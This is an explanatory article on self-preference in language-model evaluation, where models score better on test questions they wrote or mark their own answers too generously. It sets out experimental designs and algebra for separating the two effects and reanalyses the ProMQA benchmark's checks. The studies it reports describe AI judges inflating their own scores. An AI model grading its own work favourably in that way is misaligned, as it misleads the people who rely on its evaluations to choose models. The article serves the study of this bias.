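# Testing whether language models favour the questions they write and the answers they grade

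## What is self-preference when a model writes the questions, answers them and marks the answers?

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model to gain an undeserved advantage in a test it helps to run. Researchers first looked for it in marking, by giving a model several answers to one question, including its own, and checking whether it rated its own too highly. Models now also write test questions, which can bias the results in a second way, because a model may find its own questions easier than other models do. The two effects can look the same in a table of results, but they arise at different points in the test, and replacing the model that marks the answers does not correct for questions that favour the model that wrote them.

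### One test and its roles

*ProMQA* (Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can help somebody through a recipe. The model receives the recipe, a video of a cook partway through it, and a question such as "What is the next step now?" The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the questions and reference answers from an excerpt of the recipe and a written list of the steps the cook had taken. People with graduate degrees in language technology then reviewed 500 of these pairs, removed bad questions, corrected or added answers, and kept 401. The researchers tested seven systems, and GPT-4o marked every answer as a match, a partial match or no match with the reference answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.1 out of 100, GPT-4o 40.4, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 25.2.

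GPT-4o wrote the questions, answered them and marked the answers. It did not get the highest score, but that is little evidence against self-preference, because its score could still be too high. The following terms distinguish these three roles.

| Role | What the holder does | Holder in ProMQA |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Writes the test questions, and sometimes their answer key | GPT-4o |
| Verifier | Checks questions and answer key before anyone uses them | Six people |
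| Predictor | Answers the questions; its ability is what the test measures | Seven systems, including GPT-4o |
| Evaluator, or judge | Marks the predictor's answers | GPT-4o |

The answer key is the set of reference answers that the evaluator uses for marking. The verifier may be a person (as here), a program, or another model.

### Two kinds of favouritism

Generator-side favouritism occurs when a model scores better on questions it wrote than its general ability and the questions' difficulty predict. Evaluator-side favouritism occurs when a model marks its own answers higher than their quality and its general leniency predict. A high score alone therefore does not show either kind of favouritism.

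A model may gain an advantage from writing the test or from marking its own answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested these two effects separately in machine translation. In one condition, each model wrote the texts for translation and a scoring program unrelated to any of the competing models rated the results, so an advantage on a model's own texts could not come from lenient marking. In the other, the models judged translations of texts written by humans, so no model could benefit from having written the test.

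An answer key written by the generator counts as part of the generator's side, and errors in it can bias the scores even when the judge is perfectly fair. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It writes the question, enters Sydney in the key and later answers "Sydney". A judge that simply applies the key marks this answer correct and marks a competitor's answer of "Canberra" wrong. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of tests that models write, treats such shared errors as a source of inflated scores, alongside the choice of topics and the style of the wording.

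The two kinds can also affect a model's total score in opposite directions. A model that finds its own questions easy but marks its own answers harshly might get an unremarkable total, and the total alone would not reveal either effect.

### Why builders combine the roles

Much of the pressure for new questions comes from benchmarks that no longer distinguish between models. A benchmark is a standard set of questions with a scoring rule, and it is useful for ranking only while good models get different scores on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores had bunched together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) puts the mathematics set Math-500 at 0.92 on a saturation index where values near 1 mean that noise hides the differences between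 models. LiveCodeBench, which its makers construct dynamically, still reaches 0.77. A new set of questions therefore stays useful only for a while, so builders want a continuing supply.

Test questions are slow and expensive for people to write. Hasegawa and colleagues generated their 500 question-answer pairs in half an hour for about $5. They estimated that human annotation would take 40 hours and cost $800, scaling up from one annotator who wrote 50 pairs in four hours. Neither figure includes the checking. In other settings, a human-made test may not be available at any reasonable price. Xu and colleagues give the example of languages with little labelled data, and work with Bemba and Aymara among others. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, point to health care and banking, where privacy rules keep real records out of tests.

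The model that writes a test may also mark it or sit it, partly because it is chosen on merit. Before building ProMQA, Hasegawa and colleagues compared models at writing questions and at marking answers. An annotator approved 71% of GPT-4o's sample questions, against 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o's marks also correlated best with a human marker's. Readers of the benchmark also want to see a model that good tested.

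Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, had a more principled reason for using the same model to write the questions and mark the answers. When they used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge another model's answers to existing questions, 18 of 100 judgements were wrong, and they blamed gaps in the judge's knowledge. They therefore let the judge set the questions, so that it would mark only what it knew. Human experts then checked GPT-4's answers to 100 of its own questions and found no errors. This supports using GPT-4 as a marker, but it is a concern if GPT-4 is also being tested, because a model that asks only what it can answer ought to do well on its own questions. Bai and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the models tested in their main benchmark.

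Other benchmark builders do test the models that write their questions. *PolicyLLM* (2026) uses public policy questions written by GPT-4o, Claude-4-Sonnet and Qwen-3. Its bias check covers seven models, including those three, and compares questions from the full pool with questions from a single writer. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, study test collections for search engines in which models write the queries, the labels that mark documents as relevant, or both.

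If a model is biased when it writes the questions, answers them and marks the answers, its ranking can be wrong and lead people to choose the wrong model. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each rank all three as translators into English, averaged over four source languages. Each ranked itself first. Claude's average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.12 in its own ranking, 1.56 in Gemini's and 1.78 in GPT's. It came last in the other two models' rankings, so a company that needed a translator would have chosen Claude or ruled it out depending on which ranking it used. The paper's text attributes these rankings to models that both wrote and marked the test, but the caption mentions only marking, so the example shows the size of the practical problem better than its cause. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that a biased judge may also promote its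 own response style or even particular ideologies.

### Where the terms come from

The oldest name in this literature is "self-enhancement bias". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, borrowed it from social cognition, the psychology of how people perceive themselves and others. They wrote 80 questions by hand, collected answers from six models, and compared the win rates that machine and human judges gave each model. Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to determine whether the bias existed. Later writers have sometimes credited them with discovering it, though they did not claim to have done so.

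In the same month, Bai and colleagues already listed bias in the questions and bias in the marking as separate dangers. On the first, they showed that four models writing questions on the same 20 subjects produced visibly different distributions of content. This shows that models differ in the questions they tend to write, but not whether that gives a model an advantage on its own questions.

The term "self-preference" got its usual definition from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a paper of 2024 on the marking of news summaries. A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own output above others' although human annotators consider them equally good. The condition about equal quality matters a great deal, since without it every competent judge that happened to write the best answer would stand accused. The paper's working definition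 is looser and drops the condition, and the researchers collected human comparisons separately to see whether quality could explain the preference. (Their "generator" is the model that wrote the summary under judgement, which in the terms used here is the predictor.)

Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in an empirical sense, meaning that the same underlying model produces the text and judges it, under different prompts. This does not imply that the model is self-aware, or even that it recognises its own text. A model can rate its own text highly without being able to identify it as its own, for instance because it rates all text of a familiar kind highly.

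Researchers soon extended the idea to question writing. In September 2024 Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a "bias factor", which compares a model's performance on data it generated with its performance on other models' data, after adjusting for how well all the models do on each set. A month later, Hasegawa and colleagues distinguished "generator-predictor" from "predictor-evaluator" self-preference. The term "self-bias" had mostly been applied to judges until 2025, when Yuan and colleagues also used it for inflated scores on a model's own benchmark. Xu and colleagues apply it to judging, to benchmark writing and to the two combined. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which examines judges of combined images and text, still uses the older term "self-enhancement bias".

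### Innocent reasons for a high own score

A model may do well on its own test, or under its own marking, simply because it is better than the others. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that gives a better answer than a much weaker one every time, and so may be right to always prefer its own. Early measurements that counted only how often a judge picked itself would have counted this as bias. Cases suggest bias when the judge prefers its own answer but an outside standard favours another. In an example from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4 preferred its own answer, while human evaluators preferred that of Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model.

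A model may also score well on its own questions because they are easy, in which case other models score well on them too. Or it may mark its own answers and its competitors' answers equally leniently. Bai and colleagues published a table that shows both causes clearly. Four models took turns as examiner, each writing 100 questions and marking the other three models' answers. The cells give the percentage of answers that received full marks.

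| Predictor | Claude as examiner | ChatGPT as examiner | Bard as examiner | Vicuna as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | – | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| ChatGPT | 41 | – | 100 | 95 |
| Bard | 41 | 99 | – | 92 |
| Vicuna | 42 | 98 | 99 | – |

No model marked its own answers, so self-preference cannot explain any of these numbers. Yet ChatGPT earned full marks on 41% of its answers from one examiner and on 100% from another. If Bard, Google's chatbot of the time, had also sat its own exam and scored 100, it would have beaten its average from the other three examiners by about 23 points. That gap would not have been evidence of self-preference, because Bard gave nearly every model 100. We cannot tell from the table whether Claude's questions were harder or its marking stricter, since each examiner both wrote the questions and marked the answers.

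Controlling for these causes can change the result. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections of story constraints without knowing who had made them, and self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selection and the severity of the judge. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, finds that judges rank their own answers more favourably than outside judges rank the same answers, even after an adjustment for generosity.

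If a study's design mixes the possible causes of a model's high score for itself, no later adjustment can separate them. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) has models interview one another, asking follow-up questions that depend on the previous answer. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-70B gave itself higher scores than the other interviewers gave it, but it also tended to give higher scores to the other models. The researchers could not tell whether it favoured itself or asked easier follow-up questions, because each interviewer marked the answers to questions it had written.

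## How can an experiment tell the two kinds of favouritism apart?

Researchers can separate the two kinds of favouritism by varying which models fill two of the three roles (question writer, answerer and marker) and keeping the third fixed. In one experiment, models answer one another's questions and the same outsider marks every answer. In the other, models mark one another's answers to a single set of questions written by people. Scores also depend on how good each model is, and on how hard its questions are in the first experiment or how generously it marks in the second, but simple algebra can remove these effects.

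### The score as a sum

Write g for the generator, p for the predictor and e for the evaluator. The average score that a predictor gets on one generator's questions from one evaluator is then

score = μ + D(g) + S(p) + L(e) + a[g = p] + b[p = e] + c[g = p = e] + noise

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so *a* affects only the scores of models that answer their own questions. The right-hand column below gives invented values for two models, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 100.

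| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Starting level | 60 |
| D(g) | Difficulty of the generator's questions (negative if they are hard) | −10 for A, 0 for B |
| S(p) | Skill of the predictor | 5 for A, 0 for B |
| L(e) | Leniency of the evaluator | 3 for A, 0 for B |
| a | Generator-side favouritism | 4 |
| b | Evaluator-side favouritism | 6 |
| c | Anything extra when one model holds all three roles | 0 |
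| noise | Chance variation, which more questions reduce | 0 |

Difficulty, skill and leniency are main effects, because each adds the same amount whoever holds the other roles. For example, A's questions lower every predictor's score by ten points, including A's own. The terms a, b and c depend on whether the same model holds more than one role. The term a includes any advantage a predictor gets from sharing a mistake with the answer key.

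The score of a model that holds all three roles already includes both a and b, so c is only what the model gains or loses beyond their sum. This term would be positive if a judge favoured its own answers even more when it had also written the questions, and negative if it graded them more strictly on subjects it had chosen.

### One model that writes and marks

Suppose that one model, m, always writes the questions and marks the answers. Its own score contains D(m) and L(m), and so does every other model's score on that test. Subtracting the score of another predictor p leaves

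own score − other score = S(m) − S(p) + a + b + c

For equally skilled models the difference is a + b + c. In the example, A would give itself 68 and B 53. Five of those 15 points reflect A's greater skill, and the other ten are a + b. But the scores would be the same if a were 10 and b were 0, or if a were −2 and b were 12. Asking a thousand more questions would measure the total of ten more precisely but would not show how much of it is a and how much is b. Having B write and mark questions too would not help, because a and b would still appear together. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) argues that, on leaderboards generally, more comparisons narrow the interval around a biased estimate but do not correct it.

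Difficulty and leniency also appear only as a sum here, as they did in the examiners' table of Bai and colleagues.

### Swapping generators and predictors

An experiment can isolate a by having A and B each write a set of questions and answer both sets, with one outside marker grading all the answers. In the example, the marker is a person who is exactly as lenient as B.

| Predictor | A's questions | B's questions |
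|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 65 |
| B | 50 | 64 |

Each model has a true advantage of four points on its own questions, but none of the four raw comparisons gives that number. A scores six points lower on its own questions than on B's, which looks like the reverse of favouritism, while B scores 14 points higher on its own questions than on A's. These two comparisons mix the advantage with the difficulty of the questions. The other two compare the models on the same questions, where A leads by nine points on its own set and B trails by one on its own. These mix the advantage with the models' difference in skill.

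The double difference removes both. The two own cells add up to 59 + 64 = 123, and the other two to 50 + 65 = 115. Each model's skill and the difficulty of each set of questions appear once in each sum, and the marker's leniency appears twice in each, so they all cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference of 8 is 2a, so a = 4.

Ecologists have the same problem when they move plants between sites to test whether each population grows best at home. *Extensive variation, but not local adaptation in an Australian alpine daisy* distinguishes two comparisons. One compares a single population at home and away, which is like comparing cells along a row. The other compares local and foreign populations at one site, which is like comparing cells down a column. A third contrast compares all the native pairings of plant and site with all the others, as the double difference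 compares own cells with the rest.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?*, local plants significantly outgrew all the foreign ones in only one of six species, and only in two gardens. But comparing native with non-native pairings of plant and garden in the same data showed a significant home advantage across all six species combined. Some of that difference probably comes from pooling more data and from no longer requiring local plants to outgrow all the foreign ones.

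### Swapping predictors and evaluators

An experiment can isolate b by having both models answer the same questions, saving the answers, and having both models mark all of them. Here people wrote the questions, which are as hard as B's questions.

| Predictor | A marks | B marks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 65 |
| B | 63 | 66 |

A gives its own answers nine points more than B gives them, and B gives its own answers three points more than A does. Both add six points to their own answers. The gaps differ because A is also three points more lenient in general, which widens the first gap and narrows the second. The double difference is (74 + 66) − (65 + 63) = 12, so b = 6.

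In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) find both kinds of raw comparison in earlier research on judges. Some studies compared a judge's marks for its own answers with its marks for other models' answers, so better answers could be mistaken for bias. Others compared a judge's marks for its own answers with an independent judge's marks for the same answers, so general leniency could be mistaken for bias.

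*EduIllustrate* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate multimodal teaching material, made the latter comparison. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave its own work 88.8%, and GPT-5 gave the same work 79.6%. GPT-5 gave its own work 81.8%, which was 20.6 points more than Gemini gave it. The study concluded that Gemini had the smaller self-preference, which was one reason it chose Gemini as the main judge. But if GPT-5 is 5.7 points more lenient than Gemini towards every model, each judge favours itself by the same 14.9 points. The four scores support an average self-preference of 14.9 points but do not show how much each judge favours itself. Both judges also marked a third model, Kimi, and their marks for it would give some idea of the difference in leniency.

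Other studies have corrected for judges' general leniency, sometimes changing the results substantially. *Re-Search* (2026) used three judges to score models that play a questioning game about research papers. One judge, Gemma-4-31B, rated every player about 1.2 points higher than the other two judges did, and judges' extra preference for their own model family was small by comparison. Gemma-4-31B's marks for its own family, taken alone, would have suggested a large bias that was mostly general leniency.

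Strictness can hide a bias in the same way. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' requests to AI agents, takes the gap between a judge's mark for itself and its marks for the other models, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' marks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three judges, yet its result was +0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. The result for Grok 4.5 was only +0.11. With just two models that both answer and judge, the K-Bench formula is identical to the double difference.

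Ranks also remove the effect of leniency, since a judge that marks everything up does not change the order. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that self-preference among judges of medical answers averaged 1.22 positions in the ranking.

Hasegawa and colleagues used both kinds of swap to check ProMQA for bias.

### What two models cannot show

The example assumed that A and B have the same advantage on their own questions. Real models may have different advantages, and an experiment with two models can then measure only the average. The outside marker's scores in the table (59, 65, 50 and 64) give an average of four points. Each model could have an advantage of four points, as the example assumed, or A could have eight and B none, if A were only one point stronger than B and A's questions were 14 points harder than B's.

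A third model can help separate a model's advantage on its own questions from differences in difficulty, even if the third model only answers questions. Suppose C scores 48 on A's questions and 58 on B's. C wrote neither set, so the ten-point gap measures how much harder A's questions are. A scored 65 on B's questions, so with no advantage it should score 55 on its own questions. It scored 59, an advantage of four points. B scored 50 on A's questions, so it should score 60 on its own questions. It scored 64, also an advantage of four points. This works only if the difference in difficulty is the same for all three models. If C belonged to the same family as A and also found A's questions easy, the calculation would understate A's advantage and overstate B's.

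If all three models also write questions, there are nine cells and eight unknowns: one starting level, two differences in skill, two in difficulty and three separate advantages. The one extra cell allows a weak check on whether the scores add up as the statistical model assumes. With five models, there are 11 extra cells.

With more than two models, the average advantage is the own-model premium, which is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, shows that fitting the additive model by least squares to a complete matrix gives exactly this number. He reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models acted as predictors by writing product descriptions, and the same five acted as evaluators by choosing between each description and one written by a person. Models chose their own descriptions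 in 78.8% of trials and other models' descriptions in 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. If some cells of the matrix are missing, a strong model or a lenient judge may carry more weight in one average than in the other, so the analyst has to fit the additive model instead.

A bigger matrix also shows how favouritism varies between models. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had 11 models that process images and text mark their own and one another's conversations. The researchers subtracted the tested model's average and the judge's average from each cell, then added back the overall average. The remainder was positive in all 11 cells where a model judged itself. It averaged 2.6 points in those cells, ranging from 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study. The judges' general leniency varied far more, by 32 points.

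Subtracting the averages also removes a little of the favouritism, because they include each model's own cell. With k models, (k − 1)/k of the premium remains, so a remainder of 2.6 points across 11 models corresponds to a premium of about 2.9. With two models, only half the premium would remain.

### A competitor as the fixed evaluator

Studies often use one of the competing models as the fixed evaluator. This usually doesn't distort the measurement of *a*, although it seems to bring back the bias that the design was meant to exclude. The table below gives all eight combinations for A and B, and its first two columns of scores show what a researcher would see if A marked everything.

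| Predictor | A marks A's questions | A marks B's questions | B marks A's questions | B marks B's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 74 | 59 | 65 |
| B | 53 | 67 | 56 | 70 |

Compared with the outside marker, A adds three points to every score through leniency and another six to each of its own two scores through favouritism. In the generator comparison, one of those two scores (68) is an own cell and the other (74) is not, so the six points are added to both sides and cancel. The double difference is (68 + 67) − (74 + 53) = 8, the same as before.

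The same holds for any number of models k. When model m marks everything, its favouritism adds b to each of the k cells in its own row. One of these cells is on the diagonal, so the diagonal average rises by b/k. The other k − 1 are among the k(k − 1) cells off the diagonal, so that average rises by (k − 1)b divided by k(k − 1), which is also b/k. Both averages rise equally, so the premium does not change. If m marks answers to its own questions differently, regardless of which model gave them, it shifts a whole column, and that cancels too.

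The term c does not cancel, because it applies only to the single diagonal cell where m answers its own questions and marks the result. The measured premium then becomes a + c/k. If c were 2 in the example, A's 68 would become 70 and the measured premium would be 5 instead of 4. An experiment can avoid this by using a fixed evaluator from outside the competition, or by having several competitors mark and excluding every mark that a model gives itself.

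The argument applies to the estimate of a, but not to the ranking. When A is the marker, A averages 71 and B averages 60, a lead of 11 points. With the outside marker, A leads by five points.

The same reasoning applies to estimating b, with the set of questions held fixed. If one competitor wrote those questions, its advantage a raises every score in its row by the same amount and cancels, so the estimate becomes b + c/k. It is also best to use the same verifier to check all the questions, although keeping the verifier fixed can hide its own effects.

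### Crossing all three roles

Measuring c requires a full crossing, in which every model writes questions, answers all the questions and marks all the answers. The number of combinations of writer, answerer and marker grows with the cube of the number of models.

| Cells | Two models | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two roles, one fixed | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| Full crossing | 8 | 27 | 125 |
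| One model holds all three roles | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One model writes and answers, another marks | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| One model answers and marks, another writes | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| One model writes and marks, another answers | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Three different models | 0 | 6 | 60 |

The last five rows divide the cells of the full crossing into groups. Every model appears equally often in each role within each group, so the main effects contribute equally to every group average. In the example, the average is 69 when one model holds all three roles, 63 when it writes and answers, 65 when it answers and marks, and 59 when it writes and marks another model's answers. With 59 as the baseline, a = 63 − 59 = 4, b = 65 − 59 = 6 and a + b + c = 69 − 59 = 10, so c is zero.

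With only two models, this baseline assumes that judges are no stricter or kinder when marking answers to their own questions, because all its cells are of that kind. Judges might in fact mark differently there, whoever answered, perhaps because a judge that wrote the question already has an expected answer. If they were two points stricter, the calculation would give c as −4 even if its true value were zero. With two models, one model holds at least two roles in every cell, so no analysis can separate this effect from c. With three models, there are six cells in which a different model holds each role, and these provide a clean baseline.

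In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) ran a full crossing with 12 models, which gives 1,728 combinations of question writer, answerer and marker. Each model wrote 35 questions, and every model answered and marked all 420. Writing the questions took under two minutes and answering them took about 35 minutes, but three rounds of marking took 9.4 hours. Adding models to such a design therefore mainly adds marking time.

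Margalit and colleagues tested for generator-side favouritism by leaving out all self-ratings and comparing each model's score on its own questions with its score on the other models' questions. The average gap was only 0.039 points on a ten-point scale. For a single model, the gap also reflects how hard its questions are, but this effect largely averages out over the 12 models. They measured evaluator-side favouritism as a model's mark for its own answers minus its peers' marks for the same answers, and they acknowledge that this difference also reflects how leniently the model grades in general.

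An easier way to estimate c is to measure a, b and their combined effect in separate experiments, then subtract a and b from the combined effect. Xu and colleagues ran the three necessary conditions, with models as writers only, as judges only, and as both. The subtraction is valid only if a one-point difference in score represents the same difference in quality in all three conditions, but theirs used different source texts and different scorers. Converting every score to a rank puts the results on a common scale, but it doesn't guarantee that a step in rank represents the same difference in quality. They also found that the bias was larger when a model both wrote and marked than when it only wrote. This doesn't require a positive c, because a + b is larger than a whenever judges favour themselves.

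### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

This reasoning assumes that effects add up in percentage points, which cannot be true near the ends of a scale. A model that scores 98% has no room for a five-point advantage. In the next invented table, no model has any advantage on its own questions. Model A's skill multiplies its odds of a right answer by four, and A's questions are harder, which divides every model's odds by four.

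| Predictor | A's questions | B's questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (4 to 1) | 94% (16 to 1) |
| B | 50% (1 to 1) | 80% (4 to 1) |

The own cells add up to 160 and the other cells to 144, so the own-model premium appears to be eight percentage points. It comes entirely from the ceiling on scores, which leaves the stronger model, model A, little room to show its skill on B's easy questions. If the stronger model had written the easier questions, the ceiling would have pushed the premium below zero and could have hidden real favouritism. When all models score nearly 100%, the table can't show favouritism, however large it is.

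This problem is well known in psychology. *Discourse on measurement* shows how two influences that add up in their effect on memory strength seem to interact when researchers measure the probability of recall. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reviews experiments on why people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Scores had converged near 100% in all the experiments where a harder first target appeared to make people miss the second more often, but not in the experiments that found no such effect.

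Repeating the calculation in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is a useful check. Effects that multiply the odds are added on this scale, and the false premium in the table above becomes exactly zero. Educational testing has long used log-odds. Katoch and colleagues apply one of its standard tools, the many-facet Rasch model, to language models that judge. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of getting one mark higher equal the predictor's ability minus the question's difficulty minus the judge's severity, with an adjustment for each step on the marking scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) adds a term for each pairing of a judge and a question, and an experiment can add a term for own pairings in the same way.

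In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, most average marks lay between 0.90 and 1.0, which left little room for higher ones. The team replaced its linear model with one for ordered categories, which works in log-odds, and still found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves. Żatuchin detected no premium on either scale.

His data also show that a nuisance effect can be larger in own cells than in others. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions, the order of presentation decided 72% of the choices involving its own text and 26% of those involving other models' texts. Each pair appeared in both orders, so this pulled its own cell towards 50% and made Llama appear biased against its own descriptions by almost 20 percentage points. Among the choices that did not depend on order, it favoured them by about two points.

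*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that stretching or squeezing the scale can remove an interaction only if the lines on a graph of the results do not cross. In the worked example they do cross, because A comes first when A marks and B comes first when B marks, so no rescaling of the marks can remove the interaction. The lines do not cross in the generator table, where A leads on both sets of questions and both models find A's set harder. The conclusion there depends on the scale. Log-odds support it, with a premium of 0.16, which means that writing the questions raises a model's odds of a right answer by about 17%.

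## What did the ProMQA authors find when they swapped the roles one at a time?

ProMQA found no favouritism in either of its two checks. When a person marked all the answers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored lower on their own questions than on the other's. When the two models did the marking, neither appeared to favour itself. Hasegawa and colleagues varied two roles in each check and held the third fixed, which is the right design, but they reported only eight scores, without confidence intervals, a significance test or the number of questions. The results are consistent with roughly 50 to 60 questions per score, which would be too few to measure a modest effect. Both models date from 2024 and have long been surpassed, so the study now matters mainly for its design.

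### What the question writer knew

GPT-4o wrote ProMQA's questions without seeing the cooking videos. It received a list of steps from an earlier dataset, CaptainCook4D, in which people had labelled each step the cook took and each mistake. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the question type and the information the answer should contain, such as which steps could come next. GPT-4o wrote three question-answer pairs each time, and the researchers picked one at random. The models that answered the questions had to work out from still frames what the cook had done.

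The substance of the answers came from human labels, and people then corrected the answer key, so GPT-4o's own mistakes are less likely to have entered the key and later earned it marks. GPT-4o could still gain from how it worded the questions or the reference answers.

### Swapping the question writers

For the generator-predictor check, GPT-4o and Gemini answered questions that each of them had written. The same person verified both sets of questions, and the answers were marked by hand. The scores are out of 100.

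| Predictor | GPT-4o's questions | Gemini's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 | 12.7 |

GPT-4o outscored Gemini on both sets, by 8.8 points on its own questions and 23.7 on Gemini's. Favouritism would have made its lead larger on its own questions. The double difference, which removes each model's skill and the general difficulty of each set, is (22.8 + 12.7) − (36.4 + 14.0) = −14.9. The own-model premium is half of that, about −7.4 points.

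How seriously to take a figure of −14.9 depends on the number of questions, which has to be inferred. When Hasegawa and colleagues compared prompts for writing questions, they generated 80 drafts with each. If they also took 80 drafts from each model when they compared question writers, the approval rates of 71% for GPT-4o and 69% for Gemini would leave 57 and 55 questions. The scores fit these numbers exactly. Thirteen and eight right answers out of 57 give 22.8 and 14.0, while 20 and seven out of 55 give 36.4 and 12.7. (Half marks for partly correct answers could add up to the same totals.)

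If every answer is either right or wrong and the four scores vary independently, a rough 95% interval for the double difference runs from −36 to +6. True values in that range are reasonably compatible with the data. If the true value were zero, a double difference at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in six.

The four scores are not independent, because both models answered the same questions and some questions are hard for any model. Accounting for this narrows the interval by an amount that depends on how often both models got the same questions right.

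| Assumption about the two models' right answers | Interval for the double difference |
|---|---|
| They overlap only by chance | −36 to +6 |
| They overlap about as much as GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did on ProMQA | −33 to +3 |
| Gemini was right only where GPT-4o was also right | −28 to −1 |

The middle row uses the 65% agreement between GPT-4o and Claude reported in the paper's appendix. The last row is the extreme case, and its interval is the only one that excludes zero. Half marks would narrow all three intervals somewhat. The data therefore can't show whether the models really did worse on their own questions or the difference was chance. They are more informative about favouritism, since even the widest interval stops at +6, an average advantage of three points. That advantage would still matter on a test where the four scores average about 21.

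The same appendix contains a power analysis for the main benchmark. The researchers estimated that a study using all 401 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.5 points between two systems. The smallest detectable difference grows as the square root of the number of questions shrinks, so a comparison on 56 questions would need a difference of about 23 points. A double difference combines two such comparisons, so it would need to be larger still.

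Low scores could also distort the result, because Gemini's score could not fall much further. But in log-odds the double difference is still negative (−0.77), and its interval still includes zero.

Another possibility is that the two sets had different mixes of question types. On the main benchmark, GPT-4o led Gemini by 30 points on questions about the order of steps (45 against 15) but by only 12 on questions about missing steps. If more questions about order passed the checking in Gemini's set, GPT-4o would have a bigger lead on that set even if neither model favoured itself, and the double difference would not remove this effect. Breaking down the two sets by question type would show whether this happened.

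### Does the switch from text to video explain the result?

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the models may have shown no favouritism because they wrote the questions from text but answered them from text and images. This is plausible, since much of the task is reading video frames, and having written the question doesn't help a model that misreads a frame.

But models could answer much of the test from text. Llama 3.1 70B scored 31.5 on the full benchmark with only the recipe and the question, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 25.2 with the video frames as well. The wording of a question can evidently help a model guess the answer, and a model may guess better from its own wording. Under this explanation, the premium should also be near zero, so if it really is negative, something else must account for it. A direct test would be to give the answering models the same written list of steps that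 the question writer had and see whether an advantage appeared.

The main benchmark offers a little evidence that the answer key favours GPT-4o, which helped write it. People wrote every answer in the final key for 77 of the questions, while the key for each of the other 324 includes at least one answer by GPT-4o. All seven systems scored lower on the 77, perhaps because questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly while writing the key are harder. GPT-4o's score fell the most, by 14 points, compared with an average of about eight for the other six. A key that favours GPT-4o would explain its larger drop, but with only 77 questions, so could chance. GPT-4o also marked all the answers, so its marking may have contributed.

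### Swapping the markers

For the predictor-evaluator check, the researchers fixed the questions, using verified ones from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Gemini answered them, and each marked both sets of answers. (The published caption attributes every score to a human evaluator, which can't be right for this half of the table.)

| Predictor | GPT-4o marks | Gemini marks |
|---|---|---|
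| GPT-4o | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.6 | 24.5 |

Gemini marked more leniently than GPT-4o, by 3.9 points on GPT-4o's answers and by 2.9 on its own. Because it was slightly more generous to GPT-4o than to itself, its higher marks for its own answers are not evidence that it favoured them. The double difference is (27.5 + 24.5) − (31.4 + 21.6) = −1.0, which gives a premium of −0.5.

The number of answers is missing here too. On the judges' three-point scale, each cell would need at least 51 answers to produce all four scores. If each cell had exactly 51, a double difference of −1.0 would amount to a single half mark.

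Both judges marked the same answers, so the precision depends on how often they disagreed. When the researchers were choosing a judge, GPT-4o's marks matched a person's 82% of the time and Gemini's 68%, so the two judges must have disagreed on between 14% and 50% of those answers. If the same held for these 51, and every disagreement was by half a mark, the 95% interval would extend between seven and 14 points on either side of −1.0. That rules out a very large bias but leaves room for a premium of three points in the best case and about six in the worst.

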